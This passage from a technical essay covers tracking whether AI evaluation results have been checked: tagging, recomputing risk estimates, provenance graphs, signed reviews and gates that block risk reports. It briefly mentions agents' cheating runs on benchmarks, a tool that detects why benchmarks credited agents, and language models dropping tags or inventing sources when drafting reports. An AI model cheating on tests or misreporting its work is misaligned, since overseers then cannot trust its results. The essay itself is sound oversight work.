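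Some properties shouldn't pass from input to output, because a step in the process can create a risk that the earlier test didn't cover. The output then needs a new test. Zhao's example is a data set that someone has certified as free of personal information. A model can memorise its training data, so the data set's yes-or-no label isn't enough for a model trained on it. Zhao replaces the label with a measured score for how well the model resists attempts to find out what it was trained on.

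### Wider uncertainty for unqualified inputs

Another remedy is to keep the unqualified result but widen its error range. Suppose the developer thinks the unqualified success rate of 0.02 could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range from 0.004 to 0.10. Averaging this range with the qualified rate of 0.05 gives an estimate of 0.0054 to 0.015 events a year. The estimate includes the limit of 0.008, so readers can see that it is still uncertain whether the limit is met.

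The answer depends heavily on the factor. With a factor of 1.4, the range would be 0.0064 to 0.0078, entirely under the limit. A developer who wants a favourable answer could choose the smaller factor, and nobody could prove the choice wrong without a record of how much unqualified results usually change when someone checks them. Widening the range equally in both directions would also understate the danger if a test failed to draw out a model's full ability, because the true success rate would then probably be higher than the measured one.

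The developer could also give the unqualified result less weight, since equal weighting is itself a choice. If the qualified result gets more than two-thirds of the weight, the pooled estimate goes over the limit.

Qualified results have error ranges too. If the qualified 0.05 came from 10 successes in 200 independent runs, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.027 to 0.090. That corresponds to 0.005 to 0.018 events a year, so even the qualified result doesn't firmly establish that the risk is over the limit. It does support the claim that the success rate is below 0.10, but only narrowly. A reader needs both the status and the error range, because a documented check doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 200 runs.

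### Recomputing without the unqualified inputs

The most direct remedy is to report the conclusion with and without the unqualified inputs. In the invented example, the risk report would give 0.007 events a year from both results and 0.010 from the qualified result alone. Readers could then see that the verdict depends on an unchecked number without having to understand semirings or pedigree scores. METR did something similar for GPT-5.6 Sol when it published three time horizons, one for each way of treating the cheating runs.

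This works best when the unqualified result is one of several estimates of the same quantity. Removing an input can be misleading when it has a different role:

- **A separate source of risk:** Suppose one kind of attack adds a qualified 0.005 severe events a year and another adds an unqualified 0.004. The total, 0.009, is over the limit. Without the unqualified input it falls to 0.005, and the system looks safe because nobody has checked one of its risks.
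- **A necessary factor:** If the 0.01 in the invented example were unqualified, the developer couldn't leave it out and still have an estimate of severe events. Setting it to zero would give zero events. Setting it to 1, the worst possible value, would give one event a year on the qualified success rate.

In both cases the developer should try an unfavourable but defensible value instead of deleting the input. If the conclusion still holds, the missing check probably matters little. If it doesn't, the reviewers know which input to check first.

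Removing inputs one at a time can also miss a problem. Suppose the developer has the qualified 0.05 and two unqualified results of 0.02. All three give an estimate of 0.006 events a year. Removing either unqualified result raises the estimate to 0.007, still under the limit, but removing both raises it to 0.010. A developer should therefore always include a version without any unqualified estimates, even if there are too many combinations to try them all.

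Recomputation is the most useful remedy for a figure that a developer compares with a limit, because it shows whether the figure still meets that limit. The minimum rule is still worth applying first, since it takes little work and identifies the figures that need recomputing. Graded scales and wider ranges can add detail, but someone has to choose the numbers they rely on.

### The rule each view suggests

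The four views would handle the invented example differently:

| View | Suggested rule | Severe events under 0.008? | Success rate below 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only qualified results | Exclude unqualified direct inputs | No, the estimate is 0.010 | Yes, from the qualified result |
| Record everything and show the gaps | Keep every input and report the figures with and without it | Yes with both results, no without the unqualified one | Yes in every version |
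| Judge each result against the claim | Minimum for joint use, maximum for alternatives | Unqualified | Qualified |
| Let outsiders confer the status | Minimum, counting only outside checks | Unconfirmed until an outsider checks both results | Confirmed if an outsider has accepted either result |

The strict view resembles Biba's strict integrity policy, and the permissive view resembles his corruption level, which serves as a warning but doesn't stop anyone. The outside-verification view also requires someone to check the calculation. Two outside teams could each confirm a success rate without learning that the developer averaged their results, or that the average fell just under a limit.

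A developer could combine these rules by storing every result with its own label, applying the minimum to any pooled figure, and allowing the maximum only where a reviewer agrees that each input is enough by itself. It could then require the figure to be recomputed from qualified inputs before anyone uses the conclusion to approve a release.

The research on propagation doesn't show which rule leads to better decisions. Green, Amsterdamer, Sen and their colleagues prove that their methods give consistent answers about databases, and Zhao demonstrates his rules on a single illustrative chatbot. A developer could learn more by taking its own past risk reports and recalculating each conclusion, leaving out the unqualified estimates and using unfavourable values for the other unqualified inputs. If the conclusion changed in one report out of 50, an "unqualified" tag would usually be a false alarm,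 but if it changed in 15, the strict rule would look much more reasonable.

Records of results before and after qualification would help to set the error ranges. If success rates typically changed by 10% during qualification, an error range of a factor of five would be too wide. The same records could show how often two results from one harness were both wrong, which would help to estimate how much evidence a second result adds.

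Researchers could test whether a tag is enough to warn reviewers. They could give one group the pooled 0.007 with an "unqualified" tag, give another group both the 0.007 and the 0.010, and ask each group whether the system meets its limit. If the first group mostly said yes and the second mostly said no, the tag alone would be too weak a warning.

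## How software can carry and enforce status

Readers may overlook an "unqualified" tag, so software can also make the author acknowledge a warning, or block the risk report until someone has checked the result. Displaying the tag is enough on the permissive view, but the strict view calls for the block. On the claim-by-claim view, the block also has to depend on which claim the result supports. On the outside-verification view, the software should lift the block only when an outsider has approved the result.

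The views also suggest different answers on whether people or programs should apply the tag. A program can record the harness version on every run, but it can't judge whether 40 tasks resemble a research team's work. A developer could therefore let programs record facts and lower a result's status, and let only people raise it. Most of the software is the same whether the developer wants display, warnings or blocking.

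### From the run log to the printed number

As soon as an evaluation ends, software computes a hash of the run log and stores the log where nobody can overwrite it. It also records a hash of the model's weights, because a developer can change the weights without changing the model's name. Outside testers who reach the model through an online service can't compute the hash of the weights, so the developer has to supply it.

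*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a stronger version, for an agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. A protected processor hashes the model weights, the software that runs them, the scoring rubric and the prompt template, and signs the result. An independent verifier compares that result with a manifest that the agency signed and published when it adopted the policy. The agency can't later change the rubric without detection, because the old manifest stays in a public log.

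Next, software creates a record for the result, with a status field that has no default. At this stage the only permitted entry is "unqualified". If a converter dropped the field and the next program filled in a default, nobody would find out. Without a default, that program stops with an error. Leaving a field out, as Every Eval Ever allows, is reasonable for an unknown temperature but not for status, because software can always record that nobody has checked the result.

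To raise the status, a named reviewer signs an entry containing the result's hash, the checks performed and the use the result is acceptable for. The software should reject the signature of anyone who ran the test. It should also let anyone lower a status or attach a concern without waiting for a reviewer.

From here on, analysts work with tagged values instead of bare numbers:

```
TaggedValue
    id        unique, and new for every version
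    value
    status    "qualified" or "unqualified" (required, no default)
    uses      the claims or decisions a reviewer accepted it for
    inputs    IDs of its direct inputs
    source    hash of the log or code that produced it
    stale     true if something it depends on has changed
```

Every analysis function takes tagged values and returns one. This version applies the minimum rule:

```
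merge(f, inputs)
    if any input is a bare number: stop with an error
    return TaggedValue(
        id     = new ID
        value  = f(values of the inputs)
        status = lowest of (statuses of the inputs, status of f)
        uses   = uses that all the inputs share
        inputs = IDs of the inputs
        source = hash of f
        stale  = true if any input is stale)
```

In the severe-events example, the software would tag both the mean of the two success rates and the 0.007 events a year calculated from it as "unqualified". The status of the function f also matters, because a bug in its code can make the result wrong even when all the inputs are sound.

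Analysts could still hide an assumption inside f. If someone writes the 0.01 into the code instead of passing it in as an input, it never gets a status. Software can flag numbers in the code, but the reviewer who qualifies f has to decide which are assumptions, such as a guessed multiplier, and which are just part of the arithmetic, such as the 2 used to average two values.

Before publication, each conclusion goes through a gate:

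```
gate(conclusion, use)
    problems = empty list
    if conclusion.status is "unqualified": add to problems
    if use is not in conclusion.uses: add to problems
    for the conclusion and everything it depends on:
        if it is stale: add to problems
        if its stored file no longer matches its hash: add to problems
    if problems is empty: publish
    else if the conclusion is a warning of danger: publish with problems shown
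    else: block and list the problems
```

A developer who prefers to display the status or show a warning needs to change only the last line. The exception for results that indicate danger lets them through even if they haven't been checked.

Finally, software prints the status beside each number. The author types an ID in the draft, and the publishing program replaces it with the current value and status tag, such as "0.007 severe events a year (unqualified; 0.010 from the qualified rate alone)". Because authors don't retype the number, they can't accidentally omit its tag.

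### The dependency graph

The software also needs a map showing which result came from which. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a vocabulary for such maps in 2013, called PROV. Gil and Miles (2013), in *PROV Model Primer*, explain its three basic types:

| Type | Meaning | Example in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A physical, digital or conceptual thing | A checkpoint, run log, score, chart or report |
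| Activity | Something that produces or changes entities | Running the test, averaging scores, reviewing a result |
| Agent | Someone or something with responsibility for an activity | An evaluator, a reviewer, an outside laboratory, a program |

Standard relations connect them. In simplified notation, the pooled estimate might have these entries, where `rate-A1` is the qualified 0.05 and `rate-B1` the unqualified 0.02:

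```
used(averaging, rate-A1)
used(averaging, rate-B1)
wasGeneratedBy(mean-1, averaging)
wasAssociatedWith(averaging, analyst)
wasDerivedFrom(estimate-1, mean-1)
```

Together these entries form a graph whose arrows point from later items to earlier ones, which makes it easy to find where an estimate came from. To find what depends on a success rate, software follows the arrows backwards.

PROV also lets developers state the role each entity played. Without roles, the graph would show that a calculation used 0.05 and 0.01 but not which was the success rate. Developers define the roles themselves. PROV has no built-in qualification status, so a developer would record each review as an activity, name the reviewer as its agent and store the status as an extra attribute.

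Gil and Miles illustrate PROV with a newspaper chart about crime. A blogger suspects a mistake and traces the chart to a government data set that is missing one postal area. The agency issues a revised data set, which PROV links to the old one with `wasRevisionOf`. The chart's author notices the revision and draws a new chart.

But PROV didn't alert Derek. In the example, he finishes the new chart in the same minute that the agency finishes its correction, but most analysts would take much longer. The forecasters who had used METR's uncorrected time horizons are a more realistic example of how people respond to corrections. A developer therefore has to add software that checks for revisions and notifies the people affected.

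### What existing tools supply

Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), already records much of what the pipeline needs. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists fields for the run ID, task version, software packages and code version, including whether the code had unsaved changes. The log also shows any fallback to another model, which would have revealed that Fable's medical score included answers from Claude Opus 5. The listed fields identify the model by name but don't include a hash of its weights.

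By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and replies for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that fail. A developer who may need to answer detailed questions later has to turn on full logging before the run. The log's "status" field could also mislead people, because "success" means only that the run finished.

Inspect supports simple status tags. In an example from UK AISI's *Log Files*, a reviewer named Alice replaces the tag "needs_qa" with "qa_passed" and gives "QA complete" as the reason. Inspect keeps the original tags and adds her change, name and reason to an edit history.

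The tag is a good start, but it doesn't prove that Alice approved anything, because the author's name is plain text that anyone who can write to the file can type. The guide warns that "whoever wrote a log controls every field in it", and that people can overwrite logs in some kinds of online storage. Writing the tag into the log also changes the log's hash. The developer should therefore seal the original log and keep the reviewer's signed entry in a separate file.

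Inspect can also act on a status. If someone marks part of a run as invalid, Inspect flags the whole log and automatically reruns the invalid part when the developer next runs that set of evaluations. It also records who marked it invalid, when and why. The function that reverses the decision takes neither an author nor a reason, even though reversing it makes a doubtful result usable again.

Sinha's *Tracking and Debugging AI Safety Evaluations with Inspect AI and MLflow* introduces a package that copies Inspect's results into MLflow, a system for tracking machine-learning experiments. After the user sets two configuration variables, the package saves each run's settings, scores and full log without changes to the evaluation code. It can also match two evaluations task by task and test whether their scores differ significantly, which would help a reviewer compare an original run with a confirmatory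 one. Sinha doesn't describe a way to mark a result as qualified.

For signatures, a developer could use in-toto, a framework that software companies use to record how they built a program. An in-toto statement has a subject (the file it describes) and a predicate (the claim about that file). According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches the subject purely by its hash, so the link survives if the file is renamed but breaks if its contents change. The project offers standard predicates for common purposes, including one for test results that separately lists tests that passed, failed or produced a warning. A developer could define a new predicate for evaluation scores, with fields for the checkpoint, harness, grader and accepted use.

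SLSA, a security framework for the software supply chain, has the closest equivalent to a record of the gate's decision. Its verification summary names the verifier, the policy, the evidence used and the verdict, either "PASSED" or "FAILED". Users can accept the verdict without seeing the evidence, which would help a developer with confidential logs. Users are meant to accept only particular pairings of signer and verifier. Under a similar rule, a risk report's gate would accept a METR review signed with METR's key and reject one signed with the developer's.

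SLSA usefully departs from the minimum rule by reporting a program's own level separately from the levels of the components it depends on. Its sample program is at level 3 and has five components at level 3, seven at level 2 and one at level 1. Under the minimum rule, the report would show only "level 1". A risk report could likewise state that a conclusion has 19 qualified inputs and one unqualified input, which is more informative than "unqualified" alone. SLSA also distinguishes a program with no components from one whose verifier makes no claim about its components, whereas an empty field could mean either.

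Even together, these pieces don't yet show that a score came from the stated run. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that in-toto connects a program to the process that built it, but not a number to the calculation that produced it.

*Beyond Training* (2026) examined three commercial evaluation vendors, including Amazon and Google, and found that none signs its evaluation results. It classifies ordinary evaluation reports as ready to deploy, and results that outsiders can verify cryptographically as still needing research. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing AI agents, also produces unsigned reports, which anyone who handles them can edit. Its developers plan to add hashes and signatures.

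| Part of the pipeline | Available now | Still to build |
|---|---|---|
| Run log | Inspect | A hash of the weights, and sealed storage |
| Reviewer's entry | Tags with a name and reason in Inspect, signed statements in in-toto | A format that includes the accepted use |
| Tagged calculations | ProvSQL, for queries inside a database | The same for ordinary analysis code |
| Dependency graph | PROV, and prov, a Python library for writing it | Alerts when an input changes |
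| Gate | SLSA's format for the decision | Rules for evaluation results |
| Printed status | Inspect's log viewer, for single logs | Tags beside the numbers in a finished report |

### Correcting a success rate

Suppose the qualified success rate of 0.05 came from 10 successes in 200 runs. An engineer then discovers that a bug in the grader counted four failures as successes. The corrected rate is 6/200, or 0.03, and the expected number of severe events falls from

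20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.010 a year to 20 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.006 a year.

Existing software handles the first part of a correction well. When the engineer edits the four scores in Inspect, it keeps the old scores, records the engineer's name and reason for the change, and recalculates the average in the log. But it doesn't update the risk report, which still has the old estimate.

The rest of the pipeline has to take over. It creates a new record, `rate-A2`, and links it to `rate-A1` as a revision. The old record keeps its value, so people can still see what the earlier report relied on. The new one starts as unqualified, because nobody has checked the correction. Software then searches the graph for everything that used the old rate:

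```
mark_stale(old)
    for each x derived directly from old:
        if x is not already stale:
            x.stale = true
            ask the owner of x for a review
            mark_stale(x)
```

It finds these results:

| Dependent result | Old value | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe events, from rate A alone | 0.010 | 0.006 | Now under the limit of 0.008 |
| Mean of both rates | 0.035 | 0.025 | No verdict of its own |
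| Severe events, from the mean | 0.007 | 0.005 | Still under the limit, still unqualified |
| Claim that the success rate is below 0.10 | True | True | No change |
| Risk report | Old figures | New figures | The author has to revise the text |

The search doesn't flag the other success rate of 0.02, because it doesn't depend on the corrected one. That could be a mistake if the same faulty grader scored both sets of runs. If the graph lists the grader as an input to each rate, the engineer can run `mark_stale` on the grader and find every score it produced.

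The reviewer should begin with `rate-A2`, because the other figures depend on it. Until someone qualifies `rate-A2`, the estimate of 0.006 is unqualified too, and the gate blocks any conclusion that relies on that estimate. Once a reviewer signs the new rate, the owners can update the remaining results in order, ending with the report.

The correction favors the developer, because the only qualified evidence before it put the risk above the limit. The reviewer should therefore check those four runs at least as carefully as the original result, and also look for errors in the other direction, such as successes that the grader missed. Even if the correction holds up, the true figure could still be over the limit, since six successes in 200 independent runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.003 to 0.013 severe events a year.

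On a large project, a change to one widely used test could mark hundreds of results as stale. The software could recompute them and flag a result for full human review only if its verdict changed or its figure moved by more than a set amount. In this example, nobody would have to re-examine the claim that the success rate is below 0.10. If the old report is already public, the developer also needs to publish a correction, because replacing the file won't reach people who saved a copy.

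### Where tags get lost

All of this works only while the numbers stay inside the system. People will take them out, usually for good reasons.

Results can lose their status when they leave the evaluation logs, most obviously when they are exported to spreadsheets. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that turn Inspect logs into tables whose default columns include run and task IDs. These IDs are worth keeping because software can use them to look up a lost status. The export should put the status in the column next to the score, and the pipeline should reject any row without an ID. Converting logs between formats can also drop the status. Transluce has a converter that copies the task, model, scores and other fields from Inspect logs. Before relying on any converter, a developer should run a log tagged "needs_qa" through it and check whether the output keeps the tag.

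A spreadsheet can also become outdated. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists a command that excludes tasks from the metrics of a finished run. If someone used it to exclude the eight crashed runs in the earlier example, the score would change from 31% to 32.3%, and a spreadsheet exported the day before would still contain 31%. The export should therefore include the date and the hash of the log.

Charts tend to lose tags because there is no room for a footnote beside each dot. The plotting software could draw qualified results as solid dots and unqualified ones as hollow dots, and explain the difference inside the image. It could also store the IDs in the image file, but a screenshot removes them, so the visible mark matters more.

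In prose, the author types an ID instead of a number as a safeguard. A program can scan the draft for numbers that lack an ID. The scan would miss a conclusion like "the model remains below the threshold", which contains no number, so each conclusion needs its own ID.

The ID should also point to a particular version. In Gil and Miles's example, Betty's blog quotes a newspaper article's claim that smaller cities have more crime. Her provenance entry links the quotation to the article in general, so after the article is corrected, the link leads to the new version. A reader who followed the link might not find the quoted sentence and couldn't tell from the link that Betty had quoted the old version.

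Text drafted by a language model needs the most checking, because a model can drop a tag, round a number or invent a source and still produce a fluent paragraph. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) shows one way to limit such errors. Its software, HackDetect, uses an AI judge to work out why a benchmark gave an agent credit. It treats the judge's answer as a proposal, which ordinary code rejects if a required field is missing or if the answer cites an event, file or line that doesn't exist.

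A developer could apply the same rule when a model drafts a risk report. The model would write result IDs instead of numbers, and a program would check that each ID exists, then insert the number and its tag. This would catch invented sources, but a real result can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. If the model wrote "the estimate is safely below the limit" next to a figure tagged "unqualified", a person would have to notice that the figure doesn't support the word "safely".

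### Display, warning and blocking

| Approach | What happens to an unqualified result | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Readers see the tag | Exploratory work, public databases | Readers can ignore it |
| Warning | The author has to acknowledge it or give a reason | Drafts, internal decisions | People learn to click through |
| Blocking | The report can't go forward | Conclusions used to approve a release | Delay, and pressure to find a way around |

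The choice between display and blocking depends partly on how often a check would change the verdict. Let p be that probability, L the cost of a wrong approval and D the cost of the delay. Blocking is worth the delay when

p × L > D.

If a check would change the verdict in one report out of 50, blocking makes sense only when a wrong approval does more than 50 times as much harm as the delay. If it would change 15 out of 50, the threshold falls to about 3.3 times. A model that could cause a catastrophe easily meets either condition, but an internal progress chart probably meets neither.

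Warnings are better than the alternatives only if authors can tell which ones matter. If authors act on half of all warnings at random, the developer gets half the benefit for half the delay, and the break-even point stays the same. A good warning would help them judge this by showing the conclusion recomputed without the unqualified inputs, or with unfavourable values for them.

A developer can use all three. The same tagged value could appear with a label in an analyst's notebook, trigger a warning in a draft and block the final report. Most of the delay then comes at the final report, where checking is most useful, though analysts who ignore the early labels will have many checks to do just before launch.

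### Costs and evasion

Recording facts automatically takes little staff time, as Sinha's two configuration variables suggest, but it uses storage. UK AISI reports that removing repeated messages and using better compression makes the logs of typical agentic tests about ten times smaller. This saving was measured, but it is only in disk space. The *Log Files* guide, Sinha's post and SLSA's specification give no figures for reviewers' time or mistakes prevented, so the amounts below are illustrative.

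Manual review takes much longer. At ten minutes each, the 600 judgements in the earlier claim-by-claim example would take 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks for one full-time person. The dependency graph can reduce this work by showing which results feed into a release decision and which are unused.

Long queues also encourage reviewers to approve by habit. Suppose 30 of the 600 entries are faulty and the reviewers catch 60% of the faults. Twelve faulty results would then become qualified, and readers might trust them more than if there were no tags. The developer can estimate the detection rate by secretly adding known faults to the queue. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, the true rate is probably between 39% and 78%. That range is wide, but the test is enough to expose someone who approves everything. The planted results need a hidden mark so that the gate removes them before publication.

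A second reviewer helps only if the system records both opinions. Inspect ignores an edit that adds a tag already on the log, so if Alice and then Bob each add "qa_passed", the history contains only Alice's approval. To record his approval, Bob would have to add something new, such as his name in another field. Storing each reviewer's approval as a separate signed entry avoids this problem.

Outside reviewers face a different risk when they rerun an Inspect evaluation from its log, because they run code named in a log that the developer wrote. Reviewers who don't want to trust the developer should read the code first and run it on an isolated machine.

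The easiest way to evade the gate is to move a result into a category it doesn't check, such as Yucca Mountain's "Reference Only". Software can make this harder by ignoring the author's label and searching the graph. If there is a path from a "background" result to a safety conclusion, the result is an input and needs a status.

The search would miss a result used to justify leaving out a risk, like the Yucca Mountain data on lead, because no number from it enters the calculation. The report template should therefore list every excluded risk and require the ID of the evidence for excluding it. The developer could also publish how many results are in each category, so that readers would notice if the exempt share jumped from 10% to 60% between reports.

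Managers can also change the gate's rules shortly before a launch, or grant an exception. Some exceptions will be sensible, for instance when a check would take a month and could barely affect the answer. Each exception should have a named approver, a reason and an expiry date, and should appear in the risk report next to the conclusion it allowed. The developer could copy the grant agency's method and publish a signed version of the rules in advance. It could still change the rules, but outsiders could see when it did and compare the old version with the new.
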